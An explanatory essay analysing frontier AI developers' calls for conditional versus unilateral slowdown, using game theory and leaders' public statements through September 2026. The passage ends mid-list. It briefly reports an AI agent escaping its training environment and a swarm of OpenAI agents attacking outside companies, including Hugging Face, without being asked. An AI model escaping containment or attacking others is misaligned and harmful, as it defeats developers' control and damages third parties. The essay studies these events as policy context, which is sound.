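# Conditional and unilateral slowdown: what frontier AI developers say they would do, and what they do

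## Slowing together and slowing alone

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and several of their leaders have said publicly that these models are improving faster than anyone can make them safe. The companies continue to improve them. The leaders usually explain that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, and they ask instead for a slowdown that everybody joins.

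Calls to slow AI development date back to at least 2023 and initially came mainly from academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres. By the summer of 2026, company co-founders and chief scientists were joining them, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field. It now has 1,171 signatures.

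Outsiders cannot easily tell whether to believe the leaders of AI companies. For example, two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, might both train new models as fast as their chips allow while their chief executives warn that AI could escape human control. If every rival stopped, Alder would stop too, but Birch would continue and welcome the head start. Nobody outside the two companies can see this difference, because their rivals have not stopped.

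### The companies and the vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Dario Amodei is chief executive of one of them, Anthropic. At OpenAI, Sam Altman is chief executive, Greg Brockman is president and Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind changed its leadership in August 2026. Hassabis, a co-founder, now chairs the unit and is chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs daily operations as senior vice president. So when Hassabis endorses a slower pace, he is no longer in charge of building Google's Gemini models. Meta also trains large models. Chinese developers trail the American ones, but they come up in almost every argument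 about slowing down.

A pause is a temporary but complete stop to a stated activity, such as training larger models. The activity can be narrow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes this halt as one part of a temporary slowing of the company's work. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow without stopping development. Amodei used the word this way in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the next sentence asked for a slowdown. The two statements are consistent,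 but a reader who takes "slow down" to mean "pause" will think he has changed his mind.

Much of the present worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Amodei believes that this process has begun across the industry and explains why progress sped up so sharply in mid-2026. It affects competition as well as safety. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, a developer that falls a few months behind may keep falling further behind. Slowing alone then becomes a greater competitive disadvantage as the reasons for slowing become more pressing.

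A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to reach its present capability. Suppose Alder is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If Alder alone delays its work by three months, the American rival passes it and its lead over the Chinese developer shrinks to six months. If all the American developers delay by three months together, Alder keeps its two-month lead over its American rival, but its lead over the Chinese developer still shrinks to six months. A shared slowdown therefore protects each participant against the others but not against developers who stay out.

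### Four positions

A developer that is asked to slow down can take one of four positions.

A developer can slow down whatever its rivals do, which is a unilateral slowdown. Anthropic once committed to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Part of the commitment remains in Amodei's second essay, where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. He does not mention rivals there. But this condition is very hard to meet, since he already thinks that progress is too fast and that belief alone does not trigger the promise.

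A developer can also offer conditional support, meaning that it would slow if others did. The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* takes this position and says that each company and each country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a member of technical staff at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Altman told employees that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and would seek coordination with other companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

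A third developer might slow only under binding law, because it believes a rival could abandon a promise more easily than a statute. Government involvement may also be needed because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which could include a pact among AI companies to slow down. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because the antitrust problem concerns joint agreements and does not excuse a company from slowing down by itself.

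The last position is not to slow at all. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended it in September 2026, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted him to represent an administration that considers slowing down dangerous in itself. Taken literally, Bessent's position is conditional and combined with a prediction that the condition will never be met, so evidence that China would pause ought to weaken it. A refusal can also rest on an objection that would hold even if every developer agreed to stop. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then, so the extra time would have been wasted.

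The four positions lead to different behaviour only in some circumstances:

| Position | Rivals race, no law | Rivals slow, no law | A law binds all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow whatever others do | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Slow if others do | Races | Slows | Slows |
| Slow only under binding law | Races | Races | Slows |
| Do not slow | Races | Races | Complies, after opposing the law |

Real companies do not fit neatly into one row. Amodei's plan has three steps, each with a different condition. Anthropic takes the first step alone, by giving outside assessors employee-like access to the company. The second, common limits on the rate of progress, needs the other frontier developers in democratic countries to take part. The third needs governments to take part, including authoritarian ones. The first step lets assessors check whether a developer keeps a promise to slow down, but it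 does not itself slow development.

### What "if others do" leaves open

Conditional support for a slowdown is less definite than it sounds, because it leaves open who must join, what counts as joining, what the supporter promises in return, and who slows down first.

"Others" may mean the American rivals, all developers in democratic countries, or all developers, including those in China. Amodei's answer depends on the size of the slowdown. He argues that democracies can slow by themselves up to the length of their lead over China, but that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. On this view, only a slowdown longer than that lead needs China to take part. People who disagree about whether China must join may be picturing slowdowns of different sizes.

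Evidence that a rival has joined a slowdown could be a public promise, a law or verified conduct. A chief executive's promise is the easiest to get and the easiest to break. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator whom Curi and colleagues quote, points to the tech industry's "long history" of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A law adds penalties, if someone enforces it. Verified conduct is the most demanding standard, because outsiders must be able to see what a developer is doing inside its own data centres. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators for this purpose, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI capability in November 2026 but didn't say who would check compliance or what would follow a breach, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

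What supporters offer in return varies just as widely. In ordinary speech, a slowdown can be a stop, a speed limit or a delay. A delay moves one training run or release to a later date without changing the pace afterward. A speed limit holds down the rate of improvement for as long as it lasts. Amodei suggests a speed limit for self-improving models, which he describes as a change from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Altman and Brockman want a series of capability thresholds that a developer may cross only after showing that its safeguards are good enough, but they have not said where the first threshold should be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Under a scheme like theirs, development could run at full speed between thresholds and halt at one of them for years, depending on how quickly safety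 research advances and where the thresholds are set.

Companies that all want to slow down may never do so if each waits for another to go first. Suppose Alder will slow only after its rival Cedar has, and Cedar only after Alder has. A law with a starting date would end the deadlock, as would a joint announcement or a first step small enough for one company to take alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* with the comment that he would like developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. But a first step is no use if nobody follows it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's summer pause by saying that human control would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model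 delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

A hypothetical pledge shows how much these answers matter. Alder's chief executive announces, "We will slow down if the other leading developers do." On one reading, the other leading developers are Alder's three largest American competitors. Each joins by making a public promise, all four companies announce on the same day, and each delays its next large training run by two months. Four people could arrange this in a week if antitrust lawyers allowed it.

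On another reading, the others include every developer within two years of the frontier, including Chinese ones. They count as having joined once a treaty is in force and inspectors have confirmed six months of compliance. Alder then stops training larger models altogether. Governments might need many years to meet these terms, if they ever did, and until then Alder would behave like a company that had refused to slow.

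The pledge is worded the same way in both cases, but the version with the easier condition is not necessarily more sincere. It offers only a two-month slowdown, which is a small commitment. A developer that offers to stop completely would lose far more if a rival cheated, so it has good reason to ask for more assurance. A pledge is suspicious when it promises very little and sets a condition that is very hard to meet.

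### Why racing proves so little

Return to Alder and Birch. As long as their rivals race, Alder races because its condition has not been met, and Birch races because it always meant to. An observer who sees either company start a bigger training run learns nothing about which kind of company it is. In the terms of probability theory, evidence should change a belief only when it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other:

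P(sincere | races) = P(races | sincere) × P(sincere) / P(races)

Suppose a developer says it would slow down if its rivals did. If it is certain to race while they race, whether or not it is sincere, then seeing it race shouldn't change anyone's estimate of its sincerity. Someone who began at 50 per cent should still be at 50 per cent after watching ten training runs.

People who know a company well have the same difficulty. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because his employer and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed with him about the danger but wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

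*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that month to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, everyone would know that their calls were a bid for regulatory capture (rules that the regulated companies shape to their own advantage) or an election-season ploy. The challenge can't show whether conditional support is sincere, because a company that sincerely wants to slow only alongside others would also refuse to slow alone. It is a better test of anyone who claims to be ready to slow alone, and Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for legislation comes close to such a claim.

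Developers' motives for supporting a slowdown are mixed. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei asked for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader may well gain from rules that hold everyone in place. But a developer in second place could also gain from a slowdown if it got time to catch up, so commercial interest would cast doubt on nearly anyone who supported one. Commercial interest also doesn't prove that a stated fear is false, since a person can fear a technology and still profit from regulating it.

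Some sincere people also have a reason to race that is unrelated to waiting for others. Amodei argues that a company at the front can pull the rest of the industry towards better safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top", though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the strategy leads others to race to superintelligence too, and that he finds Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". They disagree about whether the strategy works, but even if Mowshowitz is right, a company could be following it in good faith.

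Going slowly is somewhat better evidence than racing, but it needs careful interpretation. Nolan reported in August 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's next flagship model, was months behind its June target while the company was losing senior researchers. From outside, a late model and a deliberately slowed one can look much the same. OpenAI's leaders say that they paused training and testing of their most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause came after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was being trained. A company in that situation might stop out of concern for the world, or to repair its own systems. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic. In his view, it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and it is sometimes forced into its choices by pressures that outsiders cannot easily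 see.

A company that supports a conditional slowdown can make its position easier to judge by stating its terms before any rival has slowed. If Alder names the companies that must join, the proof it would accept and the date on which it would then slow, observers can later check whether the condition was met and whether Alder slowed. Without these details, a company can always claim that the others have not really joined yet.

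## What game theory says about waiting for rivals

Alder would slow down if its rivals did, so it has to guess what they will do before it acts. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, gives a way to work out how confident Alder needs to be in that guess. The answer depends on four payoffs, and modest changes in them can make waiting for rivals sensible, useless or unnecessary.

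### Three versions of the same choice

Suppose Alder and a similar developer, Cedar, each decide whether to slow down or race, and neither sees the other's decision in time to react. The table shows Alder's payoffs on an invented scale that counts everything Alder cares about, from profit to the risk of catastrophe. Cedar's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

| | Cedar slows | Cedar races |
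|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 4 | 0 |
| Alder races | 3 | 2 |

If Alder is sure what Cedar will do, it does best by doing the same. It gets 4 rather than 3 by slowing when Cedar slows, and 2 rather than 0 by racing when Cedar races. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow if it expects the other to slow. If Alder is unsure, let p be the probability that Cedar slows. Slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. With these payoffs, a developer that prefers a shared slowdown to any other outcome will still race if it thinks its rival has only a 60 per cent chance of slowing.

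If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because a few months without competition would win Alder most of the market, racing becomes worth 2 + 3p. That is more than 4p for any probability p, so Alder does better by racing however confident it is that Cedar will slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' situation in a headline.

If the payoff for racing alone returns to 3 and the payoff for slowing alone rises from 0 to 2.5, slowing is worth 2.5 + 1.5p to Alder and racing is worth 2 + p. Alder should then slow even if Cedar is certain to race. Alder might value slowing alone this highly if its caution made a catastrophe noticeably less likely or attracted customers and staff.

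| Slowing alone | Racing alone | When slowing is Alder's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | If Cedar slows with probability of at least 2/3 |
| 0 | 5 | Never |
| 2.5 | 3 | Always |

In every version, Alder would rather both developers slowed than both raced, so a chief executive who says that a joint slowdown would be better for the world does not reveal which game the company is playing. "We would slow if they did" is a stronger claim, because it means that Alder would pass up the chance to race alone. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma cannot truthfully say that, but it may be sincere when it insists on legislation before slowing down, since a law that binds both companies raises its payoff from 2 to 4.

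The threshold rises quickly with the number of rivals. If Alder has four rivals who decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil the slowdown for everyone, then p⁴ must be at least 2/3, so each rival must be about 90 per cent likely to slow. If each were 80 per cent likely to slow, the chance that all four did would be only 41 per cent. But independence is a pessimistic assumption. Rivals who react to the same law or the same frightening accident will tend to slow together, and if they always made the same choice, the threshold would return to 2/3.

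### What moves the threshold

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general condition while all three worked at OpenAI. Call the payoffs a (both cooperate), b (cooperating alone), c (defecting alone) and d (both defect). A company should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

In an assurance game, where a is larger than c and d is larger than b, this rearranges to

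p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

The difference d − b is what a company loses by slowing while its rival races. The difference a − c is what it gains by joining a slowdown instead of exploiting it. Besides trust (p), Askell and colleagues identify four things that make cooperation easier: a bigger shared gain from restraint, a smaller loss for a company that shows restraint alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a rival's restraint, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. In Alder's first table, changing any one of these four payoffs by one point in the direction described lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. People who want a slowdown can therefore try to change the payoffs as well as persuade companies to trust one another.

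They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and they stress that companies could do this while still competing on research. A slowdown goes further because it limits the research itself. They also expect cooperation to be harder among close front-runners, who have more to gain from speeding up slightly.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e =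 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, the team adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

with full safety when this formula gives 1 or more. For two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, it falls to zero. Other work points the same way on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard,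 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

Information makes disaster more likely in this model. If both hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that finds a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This result seems to count against openness between developers, but it doesn't test conditional slowdown, because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. No team can see a rival slow down and then do the same, as conditional support for a slowdown requires.

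*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind cuts corners to try to take the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So a leader that slowed and let its rival catch up could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the rival was.

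### Whether a big enough danger stops the race

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether the risk of a bad enough catastrophe would make everyone stop. *The Manhattan Trap* considers states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state has reason to race only if it thinks the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But technology that powerful would also bring the greatest danger of war, of losing control of the AI and of a few people seizing power at home. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma (another name for an assurance game), not a prisoner's dilemma. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting.

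Both conclusions can be true of the same game. If we subtract a disaster penalty D from every outcome in the prisoner's dilemma version of Alder's table where anyone races, racing alone is worth 5 − D, so once D is larger than 1, Alder prefers to slow if Cedar slows. The game is then an assurance game, and the confidence Alder needs that Cedar will slow, 2/(D + 1), falls as D grows. But if Alder is certain that Cedar will race, racing gives it 2 − D and slowing gives it 0 − D, so racing is better by 2 points however large D is.

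This calculation assumes that Alder's slowdown does not reduce the danger while Cedar races. If it does, the payoff for slowing alone rises towards the 2.5 of the third version, where Alder does not need to wait for rivals. How much one developer can reduce the danger, or how much time it can gain, matters more here than how frightening the catastrophe is.

*The Manhattan Trap* also allows that a state could race because of an honest mistake. A government might agree that superintelligence could kill everyone, but still judge that it was more likely to fall under a rival's power, and so race to protect its own survival.

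### When pacing holds by itself

In more recent models, companies can watch each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. Advancing the frontier creates a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. When the risk is small compared with the profit from further progress, each company continues regardless of what the other does. When the risk is large, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

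In this model, if each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the profit from further progress even for a company whose rival has stopped. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. Waiting for rivals therefore does not cause endless racing, provided that stopping is visible.

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), relaxes the rule that stopping is permanent by letting two companies choose any speed from zero to a maximum of 1 and change it at will. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, below the maximum. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company is above that threshold. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

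The results depend on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone, and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing whatever happens is not. Between these two values, both are equilibria, and both companies would earn more by pacing.

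A worked example shows how easily companies get stuck there. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the paper sets the hazard at 0.9. If its rival races throughout, a company slightly ahead earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing immediately, and 0.3396 by keeping to the safety threshold until the rival catches up and then racing. Slowing alone reduces the company's profit by only 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to rule it out.

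Faster safety research and more patient companies both favour pacing. But if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. In this model a slowdown is harder to sustain the later it starts. The model assumes that companies count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also counted harm to society.

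### People playing the race game

Few experiments have tested how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them as rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won a prize but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

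The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 per cent, and participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. But when the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this effect was statistically weaker.

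Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis and warn against treating them as causal. The game also differs from the situation that worries AI developers. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and each player received 2 in a round when both played Unsafe but only 1 when both played Safe. The frequent Unsafe choices are therefore little evidence of how companies that would prefer mutual restraint would act. The tendency to copy a rival is more relevant, because it could spread caution as well as recklessness.

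### Why a promise settles nothing

Even if Alder and Cedar both prefer a shared slowdown, telling each other so can fail to bring one about, as the game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990. Suppose Alder secretly means to race. In the first table, it gets 3 if Cedar slows and 2 if Cedar races. If Alder means to slow, it gets 4 if Cedar slows and 0 if Cedar races. Alder wants Cedar to slow in either case, so it would promise restraint whatever it planned to do, and Cedar learns nothing from the promise. Such a promise is cheap talk, a statement that binds nobody and does not change the payoffs.

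The promise would be informative only if a company that meant to race wanted its rival to race too. That is hard to imagine between competitors. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company's profit always falls as its rival advances.

Cheap talk can still be useful in an assurance game. If Cedar believes Alder's promise and slows, Alder does best by keeping it, because its payoff is 4 rather than 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder would do best by breaking the promise. Askell and colleagues add that companies may not start cooperating until each knows that the others share its concern. Public statements can show that the concern is shared, though they cannot prove that anyone will act.

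### Contracts, signals and repetition

An assurance contract removes the risk of going first because it binds each company that signs only once a stated number of others have signed too. If the contract needs both signatures, Alder gets 4 when Cedar also signs and 2 when Cedar refuses, because then both race. Alder gets 2 for certain if it doesn't sign, so signing cannot hurt it, and it no longer needs to be two-thirds confident about Cedar. The contract would also break the deadlock in which each company waits for the other to move.

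Even Birch, the developer that would exploit a rival's restraint, has a reason to sign. Its payoff for racing alone is 5, but it cannot get that by staying out, because the contract is canceled if it doesn't sign. It could still get 5 by signing and then cheating, so the contract works only if it is enforced. Having more companies creates another problem. If a contract among five companies takes effect after four have signed, each would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation but lets any one company block the contract.

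A bargain can also give the laggard a reason to keep its word. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because the laggard loses the shared knowledge if it cheats. If AI companies made this kind of pact, the leader would have to share discoveries with a competitor.

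A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Spending a lot of money is not enough, because Birch will match any flat fee that Alder is willing to pay. Getting a rival to slow down instead of race raises Alder's payoff from 2 to 4, so Alder would pay up to 2 to be believed. The same change raises Birch's payoff from 2 to 5, so Birch would pay up to 3.

The agreement has to penalize cheating. Suppose each developer deposits a sum B and loses it if inspectors find it racing, which they do with probability q. Cheating is worth 5 − qB to Birch, so keeping the agreement is better once qB is more than 1. A deposit of 4 is enough if inspectors catch more than one cheat in four. If they catch one in a hundred, the deposit must be larger than 100. If inspectors make no false accusations, Alder loses nothing but the trouble of hosting them. With a large enough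 deposit and good enough inspectors, Birch will slow too, so it no longer matters which company is sincere.

Repeated play, like a deposit, can make slowing worthwhile. Suppose Birch plays the prisoner's dilemma round after round against a rival that slows until it sees Birch race, and then races forever. Racing gives Birch 5 in the first round and 2 in every later one, while slowing gives it 4 each time. If Birch values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, slowing is at least as good as racing when δ is 1/3 or more. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, Birch gets 5 in each of them, and δ must be at least about 0.69.

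*Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains a similar result for companies that can hide their newest models until they deploy them, after a lag L. A company that breaks a pacing agreement gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of its maximum. If g is one half, a year of secret racing yields half a year's lead. At intermediate levels of risk, companies keep to the agreement only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

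Faster detection is not always better, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each company suspects that its rival will never stop. If the companies have agreed to stop on the same day, each may prefer to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and faster news makes this less risky. In one example, racing brings disaster after one time unit on average, and each company gives its rival only about an 8 per cent chance of being able to stop. An agreement to stop together can hold if news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive. With somewhat faster news, the agreement collapses and both companies race until disaster. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow is worthwhile only if news arrives within about 0.6 units.

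Repeated play cannot sustain cooperation when one round decides everything. If recursive self-improvement gave a developer that cheated a permanent lead, its rivals could not punish it later. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once.

### Four acts that tell Alder from Birch

A company can easily name a precise condition, and doing so makes its pledge checkable and reveals something about its payoffs. By the formula above, a developer that demands 99 per cent certainty is implying that it would lose 99 times as much by slowing alone as it would gain by joining a slowdown instead of exploiting it. That may be true of a company that expects losing one race to put it out of business, but the company should be ready to explain why.

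A developer gives better evidence when it pays to have its own work verified, especially if it does so before its rivals. Birch's plan depends on a head start that nobody notices, so inspections hurt Birch far more than Alder. This evidence is weak if the company chooses what the inspectors see or wants their approval mainly to reassure customers.

A developer can also support rules that would bind it. Birch would most like a rule that restrains only its rivals, which would be worth 5. But it would prefer an enforceable rule for everyone, worth 4, to a race, worth 2, so general support for regulation does not distinguish the two companies. The details of the rules a developer supports are more revealing, because Birch will look for exemptions, weak inspections and limits set just above its own next model. Support is more convincing when the rule burdens the developer at least as much as its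 rivals.

The most direct test of a developer's sincerity is whether it slows down when a rival does, because only then do Alder and Birch visibly behave differently. Suppose sincere developers match a visible slowdown 80 per cent of the time and insincere ones 20 per cent. An observer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that a developer was sincere should raise that to 80 per cent if it matches the slowdown and lower it to 20 per cent if it doesn't. The rival's slowdown has to be large enough to matter, and a short delay in responding proves little, since even a sincere company may want to confirm the slowdown first. But if a developer keeps racing after outside evaluators have confirmed that the rivals it named have slowed, it is behaving as Birch would.

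## What lab leaders have said

Company leaders have talked about slowing down many times since 2023, but few of their statements specify who must join, what counts as joining, what the speaker's own company will then do, and who goes first. Their reasons for carrying on have changed. At first they mostly objected to the idea of a pause itself, but by 2026 they usually objected that somebody else would refuse to join.

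### From the 2023 letter to Davos

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, and that July he launched xAI. Altman objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Neither man offered to pause if others did. Musk had no frontier model to stop training, and Altman's objection was not that rivals might ignore the letter.

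In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have taught researchers little because the models were too weak. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This later objection also had nothing to do with rivals. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

But the objection is incomplete. Amodei now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too, no matter how weak the models were.

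By January 2026, rivals had become the main obstacle to slowing down. Hassabis, still chief executive of Google DeepMind, appeared with Amodei at Davos, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but "that would require some coordination". He expected AI to match people in all areas in five to ten years. Amodei thought one or two years more likely, but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and asked why the industry couldn't slow down to match it.

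Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who was chairing, said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that he could not, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. But if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, only the competition between himself and Hassabis would remain, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

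On this account, the American rivals were the easy problem, and it was up to the US government to act first. In April, Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, pointed out in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asked what stops the four of them from talking it over and agreeing. Antitrust law is part of the answer, and by September Amodei had become less confident that the companies could manage without government help.

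Hassabis went further in another session at Davos. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he replied, "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. The newsletter concluded that the executives were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but his answer cannot show this, because a player in an assurance game would also prefer a joint stop to a race. It would have been more useful to ask whether Google would keep going if all the others had already stopped.

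### The summer of 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. At the end of July, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and Pachocki signed it.

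Altman and Amodei want the time for somewhat different purposes. Altman said on a podcast that slower development might be necessary "for society to harden" against new capabilities, while Amodei mainly wants time for alignment research. These purposes may call for different kinds of slowdown. Delaying a model's release may be enough to let hospitals and banks repair their software before attackers get the model, and training can continue privately in the meantime. A delayed release does much less to prevent developers from losing control of a model during training.

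Pachocki came closer than any chief executive to asking companies to act alone. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted him on 6 September as writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which means companies would slow down before reaching an agreement. But he was stating a hope about the industry, and he did not say how long "much longer" was.

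On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a slowdown with other developers. He also warned them that competitors might refuse to slow down, according to Siddiqui's (2026) summary in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was therefore discussing a joint slowdown before Amodei publicly proposed one.

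### 12 September 2026

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. One was recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm with better skills and equally bad aims could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

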